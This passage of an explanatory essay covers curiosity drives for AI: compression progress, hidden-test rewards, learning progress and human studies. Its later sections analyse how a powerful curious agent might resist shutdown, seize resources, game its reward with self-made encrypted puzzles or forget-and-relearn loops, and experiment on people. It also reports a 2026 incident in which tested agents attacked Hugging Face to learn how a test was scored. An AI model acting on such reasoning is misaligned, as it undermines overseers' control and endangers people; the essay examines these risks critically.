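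The rewards also differ in whether an agent can earn them by thinking. An ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion its data support, so it gains no information by thinking longer. A real agent has limited computing power and may find a pattern in data it stored years ago. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which look random to a simple statistical learner although a short program can produce all of them. An agent can therefore earn compression progress either by collecting new data or by working on the data it already has. In one version of the theory, it can also earn a reward for finding a faster program, and each halving of the running time counts as much as saving one bit.

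No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given string, so the agent can never be sure it has finished. A string it has failed to compress could be noise or contain a pattern it missed. Schmidhuber's controller has to estimate from experience whether more effort is worthwhile.

### Beauty, interest and a joke

Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to explain why people find things beautiful or interesting. Let B(D, t) be the beauty that an observer sees in some data D at time t. He defines it as the negative of the number of bits that the observer would need to record D, given what the observer knows at the time. Interestingness is how much this changes from one moment to the next:

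I(D, t) = B(D, t) − B(D, t − 1)

In continuous time, interestingness is the first derivative of beauty. In the code room, with a rule that takes 5 bits, the beauty of the string rises from −12 to −8 when the agent notices the cycle, so the string's interestingness at that moment is 4. Its beauty then stays at −8, and its interestingness falls to 0.

Schmidhuber applies the idea of compression progress to a person choosing a song. A song she has just heard ten times is too predictable to offer any progress, and one in a completely unfamiliar style may seem too irregular to learn. She should choose something in between, but the right choice depends on what she already knows, so he rejects earlier theories of art that looked for one ideal ratio of order to surprise.

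Schmidhuber makes similar claims about much of human culture. Newton's law of gravity is a short description that saves bits on every record of a falling object, and he reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large savings like this. He thinks artists are rewarded the same way scientists are, though they may not be able to describe the regularity they have found. The New Atlantis called his account a "metaphor gone awry" in a report on a talk he gave in 2009.

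Schmidhuber's online overview, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, applies this idea to a joke that the "Four Big F's" drive all organisms: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects another word beginning with F gives "mating" a low probability, so it takes many bits to record. The reader then sees how the word fits the list, which shortens the record. Schmidhuber identifies the fun with the bits saved.

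This explains why the list would not be funny if it ended with "Thursday", which is just as unexpected but has no connection for the reader to find. But listing the seasons as spring, summer, autumn and "the cold one" also replaces an expected word with an unexpected phrase, and the reader can easily see why. This could save about as many bits, yet few people would laugh. The joke about organisms also depends on a rude word that the speaker avoids, and the number of saved bits does not measure rudeness.

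Schmidhuber writes that the reader saves a few bits, but he doesn't calculate the saving, and it isn't clear that there is one. Suppose the reader gave "mating" a probability of about 1/1,000, so that the word takes about 10 bits to encode, and that it would take only 2 bits once the reader understood the joke. The explanation then has to take less than 8 bits to write down, or recording the word as an exception would be shorter.

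Compression progress could still be part of what makes something funny. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber described much of his evidence as anecdotal and proposed experiments in which people learn to predict sequences of events and rate how rewarding they find it. If he is right, the ratings should be highest when predictions improve fastest and fall to zero when predictions are perfect or stop improving.

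### Puzzles the agent makes for itself

In the 2009 talk, at the Singularity Summit in New York, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected from the audience that an agent could achieve this goal better by building a machine than by doing science. The machine would encrypt a monotonous stream of bits with a random secret key, show the agent the result and then reveal the key.

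Suppose the stream consists of a million zeros and the key has 256 bits. To an agent that can't break the cipher, the encrypted stream looks like coin flips and takes a million bits to record. Once the agent has the key, it needs to record only the key and a description of how the machine works. If the description takes 5,000 bits, the agent saves about 995,000 bits, and it can start again with a new key.

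An agent could hardly earn more reward from real science, because the total reward can't exceed the number of bits the agent first needed to encode its observations. That is 1 bit per symbol if it treats unfamiliar binary data as coin flips, and the machine lets it earn more than 99% of this maximum. The same stream would be much less attractive to an ideal agent that maximised information gain, which could gain at most 256 bits if the key were the only thing it didn't know.

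How often the trick works depends on the compressor. If the compressor can use a key found anywhere in the history to decode the rest, the agent is rewarded only for the first puzzle, which taught the compressor the method. When the machine reveals a second key, that key becomes part of the history on which both the old and the new model are tested. The old model can already use it, so the new one saves nothing more. If the model instead predicts each symbol only from earlier ones, it has to learn every new key before it can predict the stream, and the agent earns the full saving each time. Even with the first kind of compressor, an agent could keep earning rewards by building a machine that hides each stream behind a new kind of rule.

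Schmidhuber's writings suggest two replies. First, he wants agents to create patterns as well as discover them, and he includes "mental" patterns, such as number sequences that obey previously unknown laws. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), his later system PowerPlay generates its own questions in pursuit of compression progress. Second, he presents curiosity as a useful built-in aid for agents that have external goals but are rarely rewarded for them. He concedes that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes such an agent perform worse.

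Neither reply helps someone who wants compression progress to be an agent's only drive. Such an agent has no external goal that could draw it away from the machine, and the formula does not rank a new theorem above a decrypted row of zeros. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) argues more generally against such proposals. He observes that when people first consider how to make advanced AI turn out well, they often suggest a simple design they believe is sufficient. He thinks the problem can be solved, but not simply, and recommends starting from a detailed study of human values.

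### Progress on a hidden test

Schmidhuber's formula tests models on a history that the agent itself collected, which is why puzzles of its own making can count. In a preprint from June 2026, Mittal and Gupta examine a reward based on test data that designers choose in advance and hide from the agent. They call this a sealed audit. Let E(θ) be the average surprisal of the hidden data under a model θ. The reward at each step is the fall in this error:

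rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

If the error goes from 10 to 7, then up to 8 and down to 5, the rewards are 3, −1 and 3. They add up to 5, which is exactly the overall improvement from 10 to 5. This happens because each intermediate error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes:

Σ rₜ = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

The agent can't increase this total by taking a roundabout path. The error on noise can't fall below the entropy of the noise, so a noisy part of the test can provide only limited reward. Mittal and Gupta describe the reward as resistant to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody optimises it. They checked the core of their proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

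In practice, the hidden test will be a finite sample. Suppose the error measured on the sample is within Δ of the true error for every model the agent could reach. The measured error is then at most Δ too high for the first model and at most Δ too low for the last, so the agent's total reward exceeds its true improvement by at most 2Δ, no matter how many steps it takes. In the experiments, making the sample four times as large roughly halved Δ.

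The guarantee fails if the reward ignores losses, because the agent can then earn reward by forgetting and relearning. In a simulation by Mittal and Gupta, the models ended up slightly worse than they started, with a true change of −0.07, but a reward that ignored losses totaled 1.42.

It also fails if the agent's score comes from data that the agent chose. In the experiments, progress measured on such data was between 29 and 30, about 40 times the 0.72 to 0.74 measured on the hidden test. Schmidhuber's formula is less exposed to forgetting than a score based only on recent data, because it covers the whole history, but the agent still chooses what goes into that history.

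Keeping the test hidden is also difficult. When the researchers trained a model directly on a test of 24 items, it appeared to improve by 2.39 but became worse by 1.50. In another experiment, an attacker never saw the test items but could submit models and learn their exact scores. After 8,000 attempts on a test of 200 items, the apparent improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24, above the limit of 2Δ = 1.64. The attack stopped working when the researchers rounded the scores, drew a new sample for each score, or used a test of at least 3,200 items.

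Mittal and Gupta then used the reward to choose what a model should practise, with the 24 families of grid puzzles and 8 families of noise described earlier. They trained the model for 5,000 steps and repeated every experiment 20 times. The oracle in this table knew which families were noise and never chose them:

| How the training material was chosen | Accuracy on the puzzles | Share of training spent on noise |
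|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50% |
| Prediction error on features that the agent's actions affect | 0.347 | 18% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25% |
| All families equally often | 0.376 | 25% |
| Progress on the hidden test | 0.387 | 22% |
| Oracle | 0.391 | 0% |

Choosing families by progress on the hidden test gave the highest accuracy apart from the oracle's, but it beat sampling all families equally by only 0.011, a relative gain of about 3%. Even the oracle gained only 0.015, so a better choice of material could add little in this experiment. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their lead in accuracy is narrow and regard the smaller share of noise as the more robust result. That share was less than half of the share under prediction error, but only three percentage points below the share under equal sampling. Apart from the oracle, the method that sampled noise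 least had one of the lowest accuracies.

A hidden test would remove most of the reward for Yudkowsky's machine, since decrypting a million zeros doesn't help with test data that contain nothing similar. But somebody has to decide what the test contains, and Mittal and Gupta note that their guarantee does not show that a test covers everything its users care about. An agent could work out the cycle in the code room and earn nothing because its designers had not thought to include repeating patterns in the test.

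## Learning progress: going where errors fall fastest

Schmidhuber's agent has to re-encode its entire history to find out how much it has learned, and a hidden test needs somebody to write it. A robot can get a rougher estimate with less work by recording its recent mistakes. If its mistakes at an activity are shrinking, it is learning and should carry on. If they stay the same, it has either mastered the activity or can't learn it, and in both cases it should do something else.

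### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues turned this rule into an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot predicts what its sensors will show after each action and records the error. Errors also fall when the robot merely switches to an easier activity, as in the move from the static room to the blank room. The algorithm therefore sorts experiences into regions and compares errors only within a region.

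At the start, one region contains all the robot's experiences. Once a region holds more than a set number of experiences, the algorithm splits it in two at a value of one sensor or motor setting, chosen to make the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor, trained only on experiences from that region, so that learning one activity doesn't erase what the robot has learned about another.

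The learning progress in a region is the recent fall in its average error:

LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Here t counts only the experiences in that region, ē(t) is the average of roughly the last 25 errors, and τ is usually 15. Before acting, the robot lists possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and picks the action whose region has the highest progress. Sometimes it acts at random instead. The robot updates its estimate for a region only when it goes there, so without these random actions it might never return to a region that once looked unpromising.

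### Progress in the code room and the static room

Suppose the agent can move freely between the four rooms, treats each room as a region, and guesses every symbol before it appears. A wrong guess counts as an error of 1 and a right guess as 0. In the code room, the expected error is 0.5 for each of the first three guesses and 0 from then on. In the static room it is always 0.5. To keep the numbers small, let the agent average its errors over three guesses and compare the result with the average from three guesses earlier:

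| Guesses made in the room | Code room: expected error on the latest guess | Code room: expected progress | Static room: expected error on the latest guess | Static room: expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | Too early to measure | 0.5 | Too early to measure |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent never makes a mistake in the blank room or the control room, so it can make no progress there. Only the code room attracts it, as it did an agent seeking information gain. But the reward comes late, because the agent knows the whole cycle after three guesses and its measured progress is highest after six.

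These are averages over many visits, but the agent has to judge from a single one. On one in eight visits to the code room, it will guess the first three symbols correctly by luck and see no progress. In the static room, about 34% of its comparisons will show a drop in errors of at least a third by chance.

Averaging over more guesses reduces the noise but also hides short bursts of learning. With averages of 15 guesses, chance still moves the estimate of progress in the static room by about 0.18 in a typical comparison, while the expected progress in the code room never exceeds 0.10. The method suits activities that take many attempts to learn, as most of a robot's physical activities do.

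### The robot on the play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot tried to predict its distance from the toy. The pitch of the sounds it made controlled the toy, but it started with no information about the effect of pitch. At some pitches, the toy moved at random. At others, it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. At the remaining pitches, the toy stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot drove.

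The robot began by trying everything, then concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict. After about 3,000 actions it moved on to the stationary toy and spent 85% of its time there. Over 100 repetitions, robots using the algorithm learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as robots that acted at random. The robots using the algorithm were slower at first because they spent the early part of each run making the toy jump.

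The playground experiment used a real robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg to bash things, and crouch to bite. Its sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. One toy could be bitten and another could be bashed, but either action worked only if the robot was facing the toy. The robot had none of this information at the start. Each run lasted most of a day.

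In the run the researchers describe in detail, the robot started with random actions and then spent a while only looking around. It then bit in all directions, and later bashed in all directions, mostly hitting nothing. After moving its gaze around one of the toys for a while, it began biting the toy that could be bitten, and finally bashing the one that could be bashed.

The researchers then built a simulation from thousands of recorded actions and ran the experiment 200 times. The robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78% of them. In 34% of runs it went through the full sequence, in which looking came first and aimless biting and bashing each came before the successful kind.

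Oudeyer and colleagues concluded that a drive for learning progress can lead a robot through stages of increasingly complex behaviour that nobody programmed. They use the term "progress niches" for the situations that attract the robot at a given moment, which disappear as it masters them. They compare the mix of common patterns and individual exceptions to infant development, but don't offer the robot as a model of a child. The designers still strongly influenced what the robot found to do, because they gave it ready-made movements for biting and bashing, sensors that registered success at each, and toys that returned to rest before every action.

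### Progress at predicting and progress at doing

The play-mat robot was rewarded for better predictions. An agent can instead measure its progress in competence, which is the improvement in its rate of success at a goal g:

LP(g) = P(success at g after more practice) − P(success at g now)

Since the agent can't observe the first term in advance, most systems assume that it will improve about as much as it did recently.

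The two measures differ in the code room. Suppose the agent's goal is to make the screen show 1 at the next step. The cycle alone determines whether this happens, so practice improves the agent's predictions but not its success rate. In the control room, the agent makes neither kind of progress as long as it knows the buttons. If somebody secretly rewired the buttons, its success rate at producing a chosen state would start at about 25% and rise to 100%, and its predictions would also improve.

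Competence progress leads an agent towards things it can learn to influence. It can also continue after the agent has learned to predict its surroundings. A juggler who can predict how a ball will fly may still be learning to keep four in the air, and can try five afterwards. Competence progress helps only if the agent has a supply of goals, which its designers can provide or it can invent.

### When skills get worse

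The formula of Oudeyer and colleagues is signed, meaning that progress is negative when errors rise. An agent that follows it avoids activities at which it is getting worse. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that this is a mistake, because an agent that is forgetting a skill, or whose task has changed, has good reason to return to it. They recommend absolute learning progress, which ignores the sign:

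ALP(t) = | ē(t − τ) − ē(t) |

In an experiment by Collins and Koechlin, people made exploratory responses 5% of the time in a stable task and 40% of the time a few trials after the task changed. That result fits absolute progress, but it would also fit a simple reward for surprise. Sayalı and colleagues compared absolute and signed progress more directly in an arithmetic experiment, and found that absolute progress better explained people's behaviour and the widening of their pupils.

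The choice between signed and absolute progress makes a large difference over a long life. Suppose an agent's success at a task rises from 0 to 100%, drops to 60% while it works on other tasks, and returns to 100% with practice. Signed progress adds up to 1, the overall improvement, just as the rewards on the hidden test did. Absolute progress also counts the drop as a gain, so it adds up to 1.8. With a fixed set of tasks, an agent can earn at most 1 from each under the signed measure, so the reward eventually runs out. Under the absolute measure, it can keep earning reward forever by forgetting and relearning the same tasks.

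Whether an agent would exploit this depends on how it uses the measure. Most systems use absolute progress only to decide what to practise next. When performance on a skill drops, the agent returns to repair it, as the designers intended. An agent that planned ahead to maximise absolute progress as a reward would have a reason to cause the drop.

Noise also distorts absolute progress. In the static room, signed progress averages out to zero because apparent gains and losses cancel, but absolute values can't cancel. The room would show an average absolute progress of 0.31 with averages of three guesses, and still 0.14 with averages of 15. An agent that has mastered everything else could therefore return to watching the static.

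### Do people follow their own progress?

In an early experiment, adults chose among 64 games, and how much they said they were improving did not predict what they played next. They tended to choose new games and to move from easier to harder ones. But people may be poor judges of their own improvement, so later researchers calculated improvement from performance instead.

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. Participants met four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In three families, the monsters' appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, people made 250 more guesses with whichever families they chose. The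 researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no goal.

People with no goal spent 33% of their time on the easiest family and 23% on the random one, which could not be learned. People told to learn spent 37% of their time on the random family, but more of them mastered all three learnable families (88 of 196, compared with 52 of 186).

The researchers then modelled each person's choices using two quantities, the share of recent guesses that were correct and the absolute change in that share. A model with both quantities fitted better than a model with either one alone for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of those who weren't. So recent progress helps predict people's choices, even when nobody has asked them to learn.

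This is weaker than showing that people generally seek progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight people gave to progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other. The standard deviation was about 0.63 in both, so many people must have tended to avoid activities where their performance was changing.

Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong most often. Ten and colleagues attribute the difference to the first group spending less time on the random family. But they didn't assign anyone to a strategy, so people who followed progress may also have been better learners to begin with.

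In a smaller experiment, reported in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 adults guessed where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They could switch between three characters at any time and got no reward for correct guesses. The researchers measured signed progress as the fall in prediction error from one guess to the next. This measure helped predict whether a player would stay with a character or switch (χ² = 8.06, p = 0.005), while the character's novelty had no significant effect (p = 0.09). These statistics are evidence of an effect but give little indication of its size.

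Children seem to behave similarly. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave 102 four-year-olds a touchscreen version of the hiding game. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and that offered more progress, and those who were more interested in progress also learned better. The experiments all show that progress is one influence on what people explore, but they don't establish a single formula. Ten and colleagues measured absolute progress in competence, while the hiding games concerned progress in prediction.

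### Choosing goals for language-model agents

An agent with thousands of possible goals can't practise each one often enough to measure progress on it separately. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with an agent built on a small language model (248 million parameters). The agent acted in Little-Zoo, a text game in which it could pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something they required, and only about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

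Training lasted 500,000 episodes, an average of only 20 attempts per goal. To make up for this, MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal, so an attempt at one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals. The system keeps earlier versions of this predictor and calculates absolute progress on every goal from the difference between present and past estimates. The agent usually practises goals in proportion to their absolute progress and otherwise picks at random.

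In eight repetitions, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category of goal. Choosing goals uniformly and measuring progress separately for each goal both fell short. Its predictor also worked on goals the agent had never practised. Its estimates of the success rate for these goals were off by 0.11 on average, but by 0.30 for carnivores.

A version that received the categories from experts learned even faster. The experts had grouped all the impossible goals together, so this version could rule them out as a group, while MAGELLAN kept picking them in its random choices. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world.

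Developers face a similar choice when they train larger language models by reinforcement learning, because a problem that teaches the model a lot now may teach it nothing later. *Actor-Curator* (2026) selects training problems by how much they improve the model, and *PAC* (2026) uses progress to divide training among several kinds of task. *Actor-Curator* ultimately aims for a high average score on a fixed collection of problems. Developers here use progress to schedule training towards a goal they chose, so its success is little evidence of what a model would do with progress as its only drive.

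### Slow subjects

An agent that follows recent progress will give up on tasks where the first success takes a long time, just as it gives up on impossible ones. A student of a difficult branch of mathematics may fail at every research problem for years before solving one, and until then the student's record of failures looks the same as that of someone attempting the impossible.

A subject can also be valuable mainly because of what it makes possible later. Suppose that learning a foreign script reduces an agent's errors by 0.001 per lesson for 100 lessons. The agent can then learn to read, which reduces its errors by 0.05 per lesson for another 10 lessons. A card game reduces its errors by 0.002 per lesson throughout. An agent that compares current rates will choose the card game, even though over 110 lessons the game reduces its errors by a total of 0.22, while the script followed by reading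 would reduce them by 0.6.

In principle, an agent could plan for the sum of its future progress. Oudeyer and colleagues define their drive this way, but in their experiments the robot considered only the next step, which they list as a limitation. Planning for distant progress also requires the agent to discount the future very little. With a discount factor of 0.99 per lesson, progress 1,000 lessons from now counts about 1/23,000 as much as progress today. The agent would also have to predict progress of a kind it has never experienced.

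Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, set out exactly what the usual measure leaves out. When all tasks matter equally, the value of practising a task m is

value(m) = progress on m now + progress on other tasks now + progress that practising m makes possible later

Recent progress on m estimates only the first term, and that estimate may be noisy or out of date. Before training begins, their method uses a language model to predict which tasks are likely to help with which others, and which skills an agent would normally need before making progress on a given task. It then prioritizes tasks that show progress and could lead to progress on others. It can also try a task with no successes yet if the agent seems to have the skills it needs.

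The tests covered 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. When the aim was to master one particular goal, the method made substantial progress on some goals where following recent progress achieved little or nothing. When the aim was to do well on all of them, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole behaviours it had already learned. The method depends on the language model knowing how skills build on one another, which is plausible for a game about gathering wood and making tools. For a subject that nobody has yet mastered, such knowledge may not exist.

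People may not give up on slow subjects as readily as these agents do. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect to spend learning something does not affect how curious they are about it. Someone who cared only about progress per hour would be less curious about an answer that takes longer to get.

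## What a powerful agent driven by curiosity would do

The robot on the play mat could bite and bash its toys, but it couldn't get more toys or stop the researchers from ending the experiment. Writers on advanced AI have asked what the same kind of drive would lead an agent to do if it could do both. One argument is that the agent would take control of as much as it could, because power would help it learn. Another is that it would spare people, or even protect them, because they are interesting.

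### The argument that curiosity leads to power

This argument applies instrumental convergence to an agent whose final goal is to learn. It has four premises:

1. The agent can learn only while it is running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
2. Learning takes experiments and computation, which take matter, energy and machines.
3. More of these would let the agent learn more, and nothing in its reward tells it when it has enough.
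4. The agent plans far enough ahead to act on these reasons, and people can't stop it.

If all four are true, the agent will take whatever it can use, including things that people need. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this for almost any final goal in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But when they explain why a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would rather not share the universe with rivals, they refer to open-ended preferences that can't be fully satisfied. Philosophers also dispute the general argument, but for a curious agent much depends on whether its curiosity can be satisfied.

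### Staying switched on

Schmidhuber's formula adds up the agent's rewards until a time T, which he defines as the agent's death. A longer life increases this total only if the agent still has something to learn. In the code room, an agent seeking information gain expects 2 more bits after its first step, so it would lose those 2 bits if somebody switched it off then. After the third step it expects no more bits, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off or to welcome it.

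In a richer world, the reason to survive can be strong. Suppose an agent learns 1 bit at every step, and after each step there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off. It can expect to learn 100 bits in total. If it could reduce the risk to 0.1%, it could expect 1,000 bits. It would therefore gain from spending up to 229 steps only on protecting itself, even though the risk stays at 1% until it has finished.

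The same agent would not protect itself if it were impatient. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values its future at 9.17 bits under the higher risk and 9.91 bits under the lower one, but having to spend even one step on protection would reduce the value of the safer future to 8.83 bits. Schmidhuber's advice to avoid discounting makes sense for an agent that should work on slow subjects, but it also makes the agent more willing to protect itself.

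Robots like the one on the play mat don't satisfy this premise, because they compare only the progress available at the next step. Burda and colleagues' game-playing agents did avoid dying, but death sent them back to the start. If it had led to a new level, the same reward would have encouraged them to die.

The drives also differ in how long they give an agent a reason to keep running:

| Drive | Limit on the total reward | What would raise the limit |
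|---|---|---|
| Information gain | The agent's initial uncertainty | More things to be uncertain about |
| Compression progress | The bits that its observations cost on arrival | More observations |
| Signed learning progress | 1 for each task | More tasks |
| Absolute learning progress | None | – |

An agent that maximises absolute learning progress can keep getting reward by forgetting and relearning a single skill, so it would always have a reason to survive, although it might need very little else.

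### Instruments and computing power

Whether more equipment brings more learning depends on how much there is to learn. With the hidden coin and witnesses who are wrong one time in ten, a third report adds only 0.12 bits, and no number of reports can provide more than 1 bit. But a thousand coins hold a thousand bits, and with twice as many witnesses the agent can check twice as many coins in the same time. An agent seeking information gain could set out to measure the position of every grain of sand on Earth, and more instruments would always speed up the work.

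Designers could avoid this by giving the agent hypotheses about only one narrow question. That would limit its reward, but not necessarily the resources it uses. After two witnesses agree, the agent is 98.8% sure about the coin and still expects to learn a little from a third. If there were no penalty for requesting reports, it would keep asking for as long as it could find witnesses. If each report reduced its reward by 0.15 bits, it would stop after the first two, because it has less than 0.1 bits left to learn. None of the three drives includes such a penalty, so designers would have to add one for everything they didn't want the agent to use up.

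An agent seeking compression progress would also need more memory as its history grows, and more computing power to search for shorter programs. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so if the agent tried them all, it would need about a thousand times as much computing power to search programs 10 bits longer. A cleverer search would need much less, but since the agent can never be sure that the search is finished, it could always use more computers. Diminishing returns don't reduce its demand for hardware, since each further gain requires more than the last.

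An agent that made its own encrypted puzzles would have little use for a larger laboratory, because the puzzles would already give it nearly all the reward its sensors could carry. It would still have reasons to protect the puzzle machine and to add sensors if it could.

Learning progress is easier to limit. With the 256 goals in Craftax, an agent rewarded for signed progress in its success rate could earn at most 256. Better equipment might help it master more goals, but once it had mastered them all, it would have no use for more equipment. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that invents its own goals, as researchers usually want open-ended agents to do.

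The argument also assumes that the agent would do better by taking resources than by asking for them. A curious AI could get access to laboratories by doing research that people find useful, as human scientists do, and it would have good reason to cooperate while people could still punish it for stealing. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would change once the AI no longer depended on people. They expect the AI to prefer plans in which other agents make few important decisions, because such plans are less likely to go wrong.

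### What boredom changes

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber describes agents that lose interest in a pattern once they have fully absorbed it. They then create new and more complex tasks for themselves, and get bored with those too. A drive that loses interest in things is therefore not necessarily safer than one that always wants more of the same.

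Suppose an agent studies a series of sites. Each offers 8 bits of information on the first day, 4 on the second, 2 on the third and so on, for a total of 16, and traveling to the next site takes a day. If the agent leaves after one or two days, it averages 4 bits a day. If it stays for three, its average falls to 3.5. An agent that stays for two days at each site will visit about 122 sites a year and leave each one with a quarter of its information unlearned.

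Boredom therefore reduces what the agent takes from each place but increases the number of places it goes to. It reduces the total the agent takes only when the agent has nothing left to learn anywhere. An agent stuck in front of a noisy television is useless, but it needs only the television and some electricity. The improvements that free it from the television also give it a reason to explore.

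An agent can use vast resources on exploration even when it values exploration only as a means. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources testing recipes, and then make only the best one. It explores because it doesn't yet know which recipe is best, and it stops when further tests offer too little improvement, a reason to stop that an agent rewarded for learning wouldn't have.

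In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The agents wanted this information to get a passing score, so the attack is not evidence of what an agent with a built-in drive for curiosity would do.

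### The argument that a curious AI would spare people

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and proposed curiosity as its approach to safety. He said that, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. Fortune reported later that year that he therefore expected that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity".

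Musk preferred a curious AI to one programmed with morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could easily turn into its opposite. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), sympathises with the first concern but doubts the second. He notes that OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and that he has never seen this make it admire Hitler. If such reversals did happen, a curious AI could also reverse, and might then prefer moon rocks to people.

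Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that in July 2025 Musk still thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't. His prediction is about AI in general, so it doesn't add to the case for curiosity.

Musk also describes the AI he wants as "truth-seeking", which can refer to honesty or to a drive to learn, and an AI could have either without the other. His argument requires an AI that wants truth for its own sake, like the child who loves dinosaurs in the forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful*. An AI that wanted truth only for its usefulness would stop studying people once it had nothing useful left to learn from them.

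Schmidhuber has made a similar argument from his own theory. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay, he predicted that curious AIs will invent their own goals and that some will remain fascinated with life as long as they don't fully understand it. In a 2018 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that they would want to understand life, the history of the civilisation that led to them, and the physical laws behind both. In a video interview that getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025) dates to January 2025, he argued that AI scientists fascinated by their origins would be motivated to protect life.

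An AI rewarded for compression progress would have a reason to preserve living things and human societies. They contain many patterns that it could learn but wouldn't yet know, and it would lose the chance to find them if it destroyed their source too early. But Schmidhuber does not claim that curiosity guarantees safety. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because many people will build AIs with many different goals. He expects the laws of physics and the available resources to determine which goals prevail.

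### Interesting compared with what

Musk compares humanity with the rest of the solar system as it is now. A powerful agent could rearrange what it finds, so it would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that some of those arrangements would almost certainly interest it more than people would. For example, it might build other minds to study, and for almost any set of values, the most fascinating possible minds would not be human.

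Schmidhuber's own predictions support this objection. In the Fridman interview, he said that AIs would eventually lose interest in life and that their most interesting sources of information would be other AIs.

The comparison also depends on which formula the agent uses. An agent that maximised information gain might find Mars more rewarding than Musk's argument assumes, because it could learn the position of every stone there. Compression progress supports his argument better, since the positions of randomly scattered stones can't be compressed, while languages, cities and economies contain many patterns that can. An agent rewarded for learning progress could quickly lose interest in people. If its predictions about them didn't improve from one week to the next, it would treat them like noise and turn to something easier to learn.

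Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to give a very high score to some extreme case that people would find boring. His example is an AI that values complexity and replaces people with random noise. Information gain and compression progress avoid this mistake, as the static room showed, but the sand grains and the encrypted puzzles are similar extreme cases.

### Interesting is not the same as flourishing

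Even if a curious AI found people more interesting than anything else in the universe, it might still harm them. Alexander points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". The AI might find human suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group.

An agent that wants to know how hunger changes a society needs a hungry society to compare with well-fed ones, so it has to find one or create one. An agent seeking information gain would prefer whichever experiment it expected to learn more from. The suffering involved wouldn't count against the experiment unless the agent's designers had included a penalty for suffering in its objective.

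The same reasoning can favour keeping people in captivity. Free people do many things at once, which makes it hard to tell which cause had which effect. Better conditions for observation can provide much more information. A witness to the coin toss who is wrong one time in a hundred provides 0.92 bits, while one who is wrong one time in ten provides 0.53. Confining people could improve an experiment in a similar way, and Alexander suggests that an AI might keep them in tanks for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible.

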